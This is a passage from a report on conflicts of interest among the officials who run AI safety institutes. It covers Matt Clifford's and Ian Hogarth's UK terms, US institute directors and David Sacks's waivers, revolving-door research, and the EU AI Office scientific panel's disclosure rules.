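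The department could not give the number of conflicts because it had not counted them. It attached Clifford's appointment letter and pointed to the mitigations in it. A count would not have helped much, since one large stake in a government supplier may matter more than fifty tiny ones in unrelated start-ups.

The register came out 13 months after the government named Clifford as the taskforce's vice-chair and five weeks after his formal work as lead reviewer ended. DSIT also published Hogarth's terms eight days later. The request may well have prompted both releases, though the department has not said so.

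The early 2025 version of the register lists about 40 direct shareholdings, including Helsing, a German defence company that uses AI, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells computing power. Clifford also owned shares in Phasecraft, a quantum software company that Hogarth chairs, and had money in Plural Platform, a fund that appears to belong to Hogarth's firm. These shared investments are not sinister for two London technology investors, but they made the institute's chair and vice-chair less useful as a check on each other, because both would sometimes have had the same conflict.

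### The conditions of January 2025

When Clifford became the prime minister's adviser, he accepted 15 conditions. Several restate duties from the general code for public appointees, such as declaring interests and staying out of matters in which he had a financial stake. Others deal with his investments.

They first define a scope, which covers any company with a significant part of its business in building or deploying AI applications, training models, making safety tools, developing digital skills in the UK, or building computing and digital infrastructure. This is far wider than in Hogarth's agreement and might include most of a typical technology investor's portfolio.

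Clifford could kehis shares in companies within the scope, but while he was adviser he could not make new investments in them or take part in decisions to invest or sell. He also needed the permanent secretary's written consent to change the size of an existing holding. These rules stopped him from trading on what he learned in Downing Street, but he could still gain if government policy made the shares he already owned more valuable.

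If the permanent secretary let Clifford sell his shares, she could decide whether he kept any gain since the day before his appointment. Suppose an adviser's shares in an AI start-up rise from £10,000 to £15,000 while he is in the job. The department can limit him to £10,000 if he sells with permission during his term, but the published conditions let him keep the full £15,000 if he waits until he has left. The cap therefore gives him a reason to wait, and his only risk is that the price falls.

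The rule for investment funds has a threshold of £2,500 per company. Passive investors do not choose a fund's companies, so the department was prepared to ignore small indirect stakes. Someone with £100,000 in a fund spread evenly over 50 companies has £2,000 in each, and could add or withdraw money freely. If the fund held only 20 companies, the investor would have £5,000 in each, and could not change their stake in the fund if any of those companies fell within the scope. As with direct shareholdings, they would not have to sell.

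The conditions required Clifford to sell his shares in only one company, Faculty. He had to use "reasonable endeavours" to sell them as soon as he reasonably could, for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement. That value could come from the company's latest valuation. If there had been none in the past year, Clifford and Faculty would agree on a price and discuss it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). If the sale took more than six months, the department would reconsider what to do, but he needed only six weeks. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024), the page that records changes to the register, noted the completed sale on 24 February 2025.

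At Entrepreneur First, Clifford could not take part in any investment decisions or give investment advice. He could not advise portfolio companies within the scope, and the firm agreed not to invest in any such company that he had coached or advised since his appointment. These restrictions lasted until ten weeks after he left. The permanent secretary could lift them earlier for a particular part of the industry if Clifford knew nothing confidential and commercially valuable about government policy on it.

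Ten weeks is a short time in government. A policy to subsidise data centres, for example, could easily take six months to go from private discussion to announcement, and an investor who knew it was coming could back the right companies in between. The conditions partly addressed this risk by binding Clifford to confidentiality. He also agreed to discuss with the permanent secretary, when he left, what he knew that was not public and how it might affect his later investments, though this committed him only to a discussion.

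### Clifford's terms and Hogarth's

The department designed the two agreements for different jobs, and the results differ on almost every point:

| | Hogarth, from June 2023 | Clifford, from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Foundation models and safety tools for them | Most of the AI industry, digital skills and infrastructure |
| Shares within the scope | Sell, or give up any gain | Keep, with no changes unless approved |
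| Faculty | Sold although out of scope | Sell at no more than the January 2025 value |
| Public procurement | Stay out where he had an interest | Stay out entirely |
| Own investment firm | Stay out of decisions on companies within the scope | Stay out of all investment decisions |
| Limit after leaving | None published | Ten weeks, for Entrepreneur First |
| Publication of terms | After 16 months | Within a month |

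Hogarth's terms are stricter about money, because he had to give up his stake in the companies he oversaw. Clifford's terms cover more companies and restrict him more at his own firm. A rule to sell everything would have been much harsher for Clifford than for Hogarth, because the wider scope might have forced him to sell dozens of private holdings, perhaps including his share of the firm he founded.

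The baseline date for pricing the Faculty shares also differs. DSIT fixed Hogarth's price as of June 2023, before the taskforce had hired Faculty. Clifford's price cap dated from January 2025, after all three contracts, so he could keep whatever the institute's business had already added to Faculty's value. That amount was probably trivial, but a cap set at the price when he first advised the taskforce would have excluded it.

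Recusal also suits the adviser's job less well than the chair's. Clifford had to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest. Taken literally, this rule would have excluded him from nearly all the work he was appointed to do, since cheaper computing power or easier visas for engineers would help companies he part-owned. The department must have meant something narrower, such as decisions that affect one company or a few, which is roughly the distinction American law makes.

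The biggest gap is that the early 2025 register sets no conditions for Clifford's seat on the institute's advisory board. The department told him only that it did not expect that seat or his ARIA post to conflict with his new role, and asked him to report any problem. The main worry in 2023 had been Hogarth's shares in Anthropic. Clifford's list contains no developer of that kind, but some of his companies might use such developers' models or compete with them.

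### The Hakluyt role and the 449 companies

A week after Clifford's appointment as adviser, the newsletter Democracy for Sale reported that DSIT's register omitted his position on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invests in AI companies. He had joined the board in June 2024, the month before he began work on the Action Plan. Varun Chandra, the prime minister's business adviser, had created the fund and reportedly retained an interest in it.

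According to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, DSIT first replied that Clifford had left the fund. The newsletter pointed out that he was still on the fund's website. Hakluyt Capital then said he had stepped down the previous week, when the newsletter began asking questions. Clifford said the role was unpaid, he had attended no board meetings, and he had given no advice on any AI company. DSIT said he had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full".

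The headline therefore overstates the case against Clifford. The newsletter understood that he had told DSIT about the role and that the department had left it out of the register. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) listed the role publicly on 15 January. The newsletter started asking that same week, so the listing does not prove that the role had been public all along, but it hardly suggests that Clifford was hiding it. The failure was mainly DSIT's, and its February register still had "None declared" under previous outside roles.

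The newsletter also found that Entrepreneur First held about 12% of Accurx, a health technology company, on behalf of Clifford and other investors. Accurx had earned at least £27 million from the National Health Service in four years. DSIT's register listed Clifford's unpaid directorship at Accurx but not the stake. He said he had never been involved in health policy related to the company's work.

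Two months later the newsletter obtained a full list of his interests through another information request. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that Entrepreneur First had stakes in 449 technology companies. At least eight of them were involved in the Startup Coalition, a lobby group that wanted an exemption from copyright law for AI developers. Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer sat on the group's board. George Havenhand of Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, said that withholding hundreds of declared interests raised serious questions about how well DSIT was managing them.

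DSIT had apparently left out the firm's holdings because they were commercially sensitive. That is a fair reason to withhold the size of each stake, but a weaker one for withholding the companies' names, and the department released the list when asked. The number 449 also sounds worse than it is, because Entrepreneur First backs companies when they barely exist, and many of its stakes are probably worth little. The register already showed that Clifford ran a firm that invested in technology start-ups, but readers could not tell whether any of those start-ups stood to gain from a particular recommendation.

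### Why governments appoint investors

An unnamed industry source who criticised Clifford's appointment told Democracy for Sale, "Of course, you want entrepreneurs involved." The Action Plan aimed to help companies find staff, electricity and computing power, and someone who has helped to start hundreds of companies knows where they get stuck. Clifford also did the work unpaid. Excluding people with investments would have left the government with academics, officials and employees of large companies, who have interests of their own. An investor in 449 companies has little reason to favour any one of them, because he gains when the whole sector does well, which the government also wanted.

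That argument is weaker when the sector's interests differ from the public's. ITPro reported that Clifford had argued for letting AI companies train their systems on copyrighted material, which angered writers, musicians and film-makers. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, objected that the government was listening to people who stood to benefit. Clifford may well believe that the exemption is good for the country, as many people without investments do, in which case selling his shares would not have changed his mind.

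The industry source's complaint was about how much the government relied on one person. It asked an investor to write the policy, then accepted all 50 of his recommendations on the day it published them. Ministers could have addressed this procedural problem without losing his expertise, for instance by asking the creative industries and consumer groups to respond to the recommendations before accepting them. Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, similarly urged ministers to consult a wider circle of experts.

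### The move to Anthropic

On 2 September 2026 Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. He would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, as part of a policy team of about 70 people, according to The Stack. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* reported that the job was full-time, but he planned to remain ARIA's part-time chair.

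ARIA was an Anthropic customer and held commercial licences with it and other AI providers. The agency told the technology publication Sifted that the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which had taken over responsibility for ARIA, had formally reviewed the arrangement. Clifford would withdraw from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. Anthropic told Sifted that he had no involvement in or sight of ARIA's commercial discussions with the company, which ARIA's executives handled behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers. The company had also said that the new role would not conflict with his work at the agency, according to *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026).

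Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, disagreed. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, she called Clifford's plan to keep both jobs "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect valuable information held by ARIA, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

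The licence was the less important of the two conflicts, because ARIA's staff could buy software without consulting their chair. Information was a harder problem, because ARIA's board may see confidential plans from researchers and start-ups that Anthropic might want to compete with, hire from or buy. Tom Darling, a campaigner, made this point in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, and noted that Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups that year. An ethical wall around the licence would not have stopped Clifford from learning about such companies at an ordinary board meeting.

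On 7 September Clifford announced that he would step down from ARIA, writing that he did not want his new role to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford told Darling on social media that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, since Onwurah had objected to the arrangement in her letter without calling for his resignation. Clifford agreed to the business secretary's request to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

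Onwurah welcomed the decision but said important questions remained. On the same day Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, sent the business secretary six questions of his own in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked whether the department had considered how the arrangement would look to the public, and whether it would publish its assessment. He also complained that nobody had told his committee about the resignation.

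### The government's reply

McDonald, the science minister, answered Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August. He was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage. For his last two months, the department added stricter terms:

- Clifford had to stay out of decisions on the wider AI sector that might benefit Anthropic disproportionately.
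- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic.
- He could not use his position to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile.
- He had to raise concerns if Anthropic took a public position that might conflict with his duties as chair.
- ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

These terms are sensible for a short handover, but they also show why the original plan was unlikely to last. Much of ARIA's work concerns AI, so a chair who avoided every decision that could benefit Anthropic might have missed a good part of the job.

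McDonald said he was confident in the safeguards but asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts. He did not enclose the August assessment or answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough. He also did not mention in the letter when Clifford and Anthropic had begun to discuss the job, which is when the conflict would have started.

The letter dealt only with ARIA, but Clifford's time as the prime minister's adviser also raised questions. In February 2025, a month after he took that post, the government signed a non-binding memorandum with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It is not publicly known whether he had any part in it, and there is no sign that he was considering a job there at the time. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that taking detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company so soon could weaken the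 government's position when it later wanted to urge caution.

Rishi Sunak had already joined Anthropic as a paid, part-time senior adviser in 2025, and said he would give his earnings to charity. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) set conditions barring him from lobbying the British government for two years after leaving office, and found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job. Clifford's job consists of dealing with governments, but the published conditions of his adviser role did not restrict lobbying after he left. Darling called for a compulsory waiting period before policymakers can join companies affected by their work.

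The UK institute also needs Anthropic's goodwill to get the company's models for testing. A week after Clifford's announcement, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Nothing published connects that decision with Clifford. By December relations seemed good again, at least officially. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer to an MP, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore described the institute's relationship with Anthropic as strong and said the institute continued to test the most capable models before their release. The government does not appear to have said whether Clifford had left the institute's advisory board before he joined Anthropic.

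## The US institute under the second Trump administration

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, moved to Anthropic before Clifford did. She left the government on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. During her year as director, she oversaw the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's short biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*. Nobody appears to have produced evidence that, as director, she favoured Anthropic or was discussing a job there.

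Elham Tabassi, the institute's first chief technology officer, went to the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Christiano stayed on as an adviser and later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit.

### The rules on Kelly's next job

American law did not stop Kelly from joining a company whose models her institute had tested. Section 207 of title 18, the criminal statute on former officials, mainly restricts whom they may contact for a new employer:

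| Length of the ban | What it would stop Kelly from doing for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Permanent | Trying to influence any federal official on a matter between specific parties that she had worked on personally |
| Two years | The same, for matters that were under her official responsibility in her last year |
| One year, for senior officials | Seeking official action from her former agency on any subject |

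The 2024 testing agreement with Anthropic is probably a matter between specific parties, which would permanently bar Kelly from lobbying the government about it on the company's behalf. A new agreement might count as a separate matter that the ban would not cover. She could also explain to colleagues how the institute worked and let them contact the government. Since her job is not in government relations, these limits may have had very little effect on her or Anthropic.

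The rules that applied before she left matter more for the integrity of the tests. Section 208 would have barred her from matters affecting Anthropic as soon as she began negotiating for a job there. Under the STOCK Act of 2012, officials who file public financial reports must notify their ethics office within three business days of starting job negotiations. Agencies do not routinely publish these notices, so outsiders usually cannot tell when talks began. In Britain, by contrast, the advisory committee published the conditions it set for Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic.

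### A new purpose

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI stayed inside NIST and became "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems, according to a NIST presentation (2025).

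A testing body that is also the industry's contact point has an extra reason to stay on good terms with companies. But the change was smaller than Lutnick's language suggested, because CAISI kept testing models for dangerous abilities. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to work with American developers against security risks such as hackers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI later agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit its new instructions.

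These additions made recusal somewhat easier. A recruit who had just left OpenAI or Anthropic could work on only one company when the institute had agreements with just those two, but could work on four once it had agreements with five. The additions help less when a recruit still holds private shares, since the recruit may also have to stay out of tests of rivals.

### Collin Burns's four days as director

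Interim leaders appear to have run the institute for more than a year after Kelly left. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as director. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic.

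The department's account was more polite. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. This may be a gentler description of the same event, since new employees are often still completing paperwork in their first week. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that many people believed hostility towards Anthropic was the reason. The administration does not appear to have confirmed this.

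Anthropic and the government were already in a serious dispute. Talks over how the Pentagon could use the company's AI in classified settings had broken down earlier that year, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The administration then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it normally applies to foreign adversaries, and lawsuits followed. But the government also needed to understand Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, which the company had released to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities. The National Security Agency was reportedly using it.

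There was an ordinary conflict-of-interest argument against appointing Burns. The impartiality rule would normally have kept him out of matters involving Anthropic for a year after he left the company, and any Anthropic shares he still owned could have kept him out for longer. A director who could not discuss Mythos would have been a handicap in the spring of 2026, and the department could reasonably have preferred a candidate without that problem.

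The department must have known where Burns had worked when it hired him, and the law already provided remedies for the conflict. The department could have assigned Anthropic's tests to a deputy for a year, but no published account mentions that it tried this or found that he had broken a rule. The accounts also mention no objection to his time at OpenAI, which would have raised a similar concern about loyalty to a former employer. If the Post's sources were right, officials were probably more worried about having someone from a company they were fighting in charge of a government office than about a private interest.

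A conflict-of-interest rule applies to people from every company and stops applying to them once they sell their shares or enough time passes. Excluding people because the government is in a dispute with their former employer depends on who is in office and which companies those officials dislike. It also makes recruitment harder, because people at AI companies will be less willing to give up unvested shares after seeing a director lose the job within a week.

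Anthropic might also reasonably doubt that the institute would judge its models fairly. Conflict-of-interest rules do little to protect a company from a hostile government. Testing is voluntary, so a company that expects unfair treatment can refuse access.

### The directors since April 2026

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. His appointment does not seem to have caused any dispute over ties to an AI company, but he resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement had called him "the next Director" without mentioning a short term. Khanna cited press reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, and asked Lutnick to explain.

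Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. He had become director of NIST on 30 June, so he now ran both the agency and the institute. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, and no appointment appears to have followed by early December.

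| Director | In the post | Publicly reported concern about company ties |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | None when appointed; later joined Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | Had worked at Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | None |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | None |

Raman has no known stake in an AI company, but his employer, the Commerce Department, has invested in semiconductor and critical mineral companies. Senators questioned him about these equity deals at his nomination hearing in March (Zhang, 2026). AI developers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so a department that owns part of a chip company may gain when they expand. Under Section 208, the government's own shareholdings do not require anyone to step aside.

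### The White House takes closer control

The institute was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official said the move would fix coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

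Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

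Political pressure could produce the same misleading test results as a conflict of interest, though it is not one if nobody involved has a private stake. The institute had also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, according to the Associated Press, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Khanna was particularly concerned about Chinese models. Under the AI Action Plan, the institute was supposed to check them for censorship and Communist Party talking points and publish the results where appropriate, but its latest evaluations reportedly did not cover this.

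Publication is one of the few ways for outsiders to check whether a tester's ties have affected the work. If a company's former employee tests that company's model and the institute publishes the method, another group can repeat the test. Without publication, outsiders must trust the institute's ethics office, whose recusal decisions are also mostly private.

### The waivers for David Sacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, joined the White House in 2025 as Trump's part-time adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and kept his role at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He never worked at the institute, but he influenced it indirectly as one of three officials who signed the AI Action Plan. His case is the clearest public example of how the American government can let an official work on an industry in which he has invested.

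Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own, according to Weiss (2025), *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. They had owned Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies directly. Sacks also sold his interests in several companies involved in AI, including Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Michigan Public, 2025). He and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

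The White House issued two waivers covering David Sacks's remaining interests. The first, in March 2025, covered crypto, and the second, in June, covered his AI holdings, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. White House counsel David Warrington wrote the March waiver. In a passage quoted by The Lever, he waived any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry".

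The quoted passage makes the waiver narrower than headlines about a "blanket" exemption suggest. It covers matters that affect a whole class, such as a rule for every crypto exchange, but not those about one named company, such as an investigation of a single exchange. A similar waiver for AI would let an official help write guidance for all developers of advanced models, but not test one company's model. It would therefore be of little use to most of the institute's technical staff.

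### How a large holding can count as small

Warrington used a type of waiver available to any federal employee, so he had to judge Sacks's remaining interests too small to be likely to affect Sacks's integrity. The regulations let the official making this judgement consider a holding's share of the employee's total assets as well as its dollar value. Warrington put the remaining crypto interests at under 4% of Sacks's total investment assets.

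The percentage can hide a large sum. Suppose an official has $1 billion in investments, with $40 million of it, or 4%, in an industry he advises on. If his policy raises the value of that industry by 10%, he gains $4 million, but his total wealth rises by only 0.4%. A junior official with $400,000 in savings and the same 4% share would own $16,000 of the industry's stock and gain $1,600. (These figures are invented, and Sacks's total wealth is not public.)

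Treating the two officials alike makes some sense. A rich person may care less about an extra million than a poorer one, and someone with most of his wealth elsewhere has less reason to bend a policy for a small part of it. But $4 million would still tempt many people. The calculation also lets a richer official keep a larger stake in the industry, which most of the public would probably find hard to accept.

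Outsiders could not check the percentage because the White House had disclosed its reasoning without the figures behind it. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee pointed out that Sacks's financial disclosure report was not available, so "the public cannot verify the waiver's factual claims".

### What critics and Sacks said

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous and objective analysis. It added to the suspicion that Warrington, the White House counsel who wrote the waivers, worked for the president who had chosen Sacks. Trump had also dismissed the head of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the first waiver. However, the law gives the decision to grant a waiver to the official responsible for the appointment, so Warrington's role was not irregular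 in itself.

Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary status for people whom the government expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. In a September 2025 letter released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), Warren and other lawmakers asked how many days he had served and said they were investigating whether he had exceeded the limit. They did not claim to have proved that he had.

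A spokeswoman for Sacks told The New York Times that year that the conflict-of-interest story was false. She said that he had followed the rules for special government employees, that the Office of Government Ethics had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell, and that government service had cost him money. The sales support the last claim, since an investor who sells a stake in xAI gives up its later growth. They do not show whether he could benefit from the investments he kept. Nor does the number of those investments, because many of the stakes may be tiny or worthless, as with Clifford's 449 companies.

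Sacks left the White House job in 2026 and joined the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). By November Trump had asked the council for a report on AI risks.

Reporters were describing the American waiver within ten days of its date, whereas Hogarth's agreement took 16 months to reach the public. Hogarth's financial terms were stricter. He had to give up any gain from companies within the taskforce's scope, whereas Sacks could keep his remaining investments and whatever they earned while he advised the president. Clifford's later terms were closer to Sacks's, except that Clifford was barred from investment decisions at his own firm.

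### Does the hope of a job make officials lenient?

Officials who sell their shares may still have a conflict of interest over the job they want next. They may go easy on a company in the hope that it will hire them, or they may work harder and be stricter because employers want people who have shown that they know the subject. Researchers have found evidence of both effects, in different agencies.

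deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On average, enforcement was tougher in cases handled by lawyers who later left for private law firms, though the study also found signs of leniency among some groups of lawyers.

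This fits the theory that lawyers use their cases to show off their skill. It does not prove that the hope of a job made anyone tougher, because law firms may hire the lawyers who were already the most aggressive. The consequences for the public are similar under either explanation, since the lawyers who left did not do worse work on average.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) reached a less comforting result in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a study of examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office. They found that examiners were roughly ten percentage points more likely to grant a patent to a firm that later hired them than to other firms. For example, an examiner who normally approved 67 of every 100 applications would approve about 77 of every 100 from a future employer.

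Two findings in the study cast doubt on the innocent explanation that examiners go to work for firms with better applications. Other researchers and inventors cited the extra patents less often, which suggests that they were of lower quality. Examiners were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. This pattern is what one would expect if examiners were trying to please possible employers, though it doesn't show what any individual was thinking.

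### Lawyers, patent examiners and model testers

The two agencies probably differ because of what an employer can see and what it wants. An SEC lawyer argues against skilled opponents in a public case, so a law firm that watches its client lose learns that the lawyer is good and may want to hire them. A patent examiner works mostly out of sight, and a firm that receives a patent gets what it wanted without learning much about the examiner's skill.

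AI companies hire people to break their models' safeguards, so a government tester who finds a serious weakness in an unreleased model has shown that they can do such a job very well. The company can also fix the weakness before criminals find it. The prospect of a job at the company may well make testers more thorough when they look for such weaknesses.

The incentive changes once the tester has found the problem and must describe it. A company may be grateful for a private warning but dislike a public statement that its model could help someone build a weapon. Softening the wording or accepting a weak fix is more like granting a patent, because it benefits the company and few other people would notice.

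Testers also have fewer possible employers than SEC lawyers, who can apply to many other law firms if they annoy one. A tester who annoys one frontier AI company may lose a large part of the job market for that expertise. But these companies compete hard for testers, and a tester with a strong reputation can also work at a university or a non-profit.

Bias at an AI institute can't be estimated from either study. The SEC cases involved sums of money that could be compared, and the patent office makes enough similar decisions for a small bias to show up in statistics. An AI institute tests a few models a year, each different from the last, and its results are often secret. Directors are even harder to study because they mostly negotiate access and decide what to publish instead of running tests.

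The studies suggest that people are stricter when others can see their work. When the US institute published its assessments, a tester could build a reputation with universities, other governments and rival companies by finding what others had missed. Now that it has stopped publishing them, the company being tested may be the only potential employer that knows how good the tester's work was.

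## The European AI Office and institutes in other countries

The European Union's AI Office enforces a law, unlike the British and American institutes. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act of 2024. The Commission can demand information from a provider, evaluate its model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Office was to start enforcing them in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

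A conflict of interest at the Office could distort a legal decision as well as a test or advice, and could give a company grounds to have the decision overturned. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) warned the Commission that AI providers would win such challenges if its expert advisers were not objectively impartial. The ICCL cited D&A Pharma, a March 2024 case that a drug company had won with this argument. On that reasoning, a provider might escape a fine it deserved because an adviser on the case owned shares in a rival.

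Commission officials take the AI Office's decisions. The EU's Staff Regulations bar them from handling matters in which they have a personal interest. For two years after leaving, they must tell the Commission about any new job. The Commission no longer lets staff on temporary leave take jobs that risk a conflict of interest, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*. The rules for the outside experts who advise the Office are more specific to AI, and the public can see much more of how they work.

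### The rules for the scientific panel

The AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to support enforcement. Its members can warn the Office that a model poses a systemic risk, advise on which models should face stricter rules, and help design tests. The Commission can also appoint a member to evaluate a model on its behalf.

Panel members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them, during their two-year term, from working for a provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. This applies to providers of any AI system, not only the few companies that build the most advanced models. The regulation does not cover past jobs and sets no waiting period between leaving a company and joining the panel.

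An earlier, stricter draft from October 2024 required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), a legal news summary.

Applicants had to declare their other ties on a form attached to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025):

| Tie | What the expert must declare |
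|---|---|
| Jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts | Any in the past five years with an organisation that has an interest in the field |
| Boards and scientific advisory bodies | Any part in their decisions in the past five years |
| Research support | Any in the past five years, including support for the expert's institution |
| Shares | Current holdings above €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of its votes |
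| Patents and other intellectual property | Any that the panel's work might affect |
| Testimony and advocacy | Any in the field in the past five years, on behalf of an organisation or in a post |
| Family | Interests of a spouse, child or parent that could seem to undermine independence |

The question on research support covers non-profit funders as well as companies. An expert whose laboratory had a recent grant from Open Philanthropy would probably have to declare it, although the American impartiality rule mostly does not cover such ties. The question would also cover any recent gift from Google to Mila, the institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, now a panel member.

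The question on shares is less thorough. An expert with €9,000 in each of five AI companies owns €45,000 of AI stock but would not have to list any of it, because each holding is below the threshold. Someone who sold a large stake the week before applying would not have to list it either. A final question covers anything else that could seem to undermine the expert's independence, but the expert decides what that includes.

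### How the Commission handles a declared interest

Commission staff check each applicant's declaration of interests against public information, such as the applicant's publications, and decide whether there is a conflict. If there is, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes. Experts must update their declarations when their circumstances change, including when they have relevant work coming up, and the Commission can dismiss those who do not.

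The Commission considers conflicts again whenever it assigns a task. Suppose an expert left an AI company 18 months ago, now works at a university and still holds €200,000 of the company's shares. The regulation does not bar her from the panel, so the Commission could appoint her but keep her away from that company's models, and from a rival's if the outcome might affect her shares. An American official with the same holding would risk prosecution for working on those models without a waiver. The European rules give the staff who manage the panel more discretion.

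Recusal is more practical on the Commission's 60-member panel than at a small institute, because a task usually needs at most three people, a lead author and two contributors. A majority of members must support a formal warning about a model, so one expert cannot issue one alone. When the panel asks for a company's confidential information, only the members working on that task may see it, whereas Hogarth and Clifford mostly only had to promise confidentiality.

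The Commission must publish members' names, CVs and declarations. It must also publish their opinions, unless these contain confidential material. It keeps the declarations online while members serve but asks search engines not to list them, which is a sensible compromise because the forms may name parents or children. By contrast, the UK institute publishes nothing about the interests of its ordinary researchers.

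The regulation does not require the Commission to publish what it decided about each declaration. A reader may therefore learn that an expert consulted for an AI company but not whether the Commission kept the expert off that company's case. The Commission could provide most of the missing information by publishing one line about each restriction.

### Can the Commission manage these conflicts?

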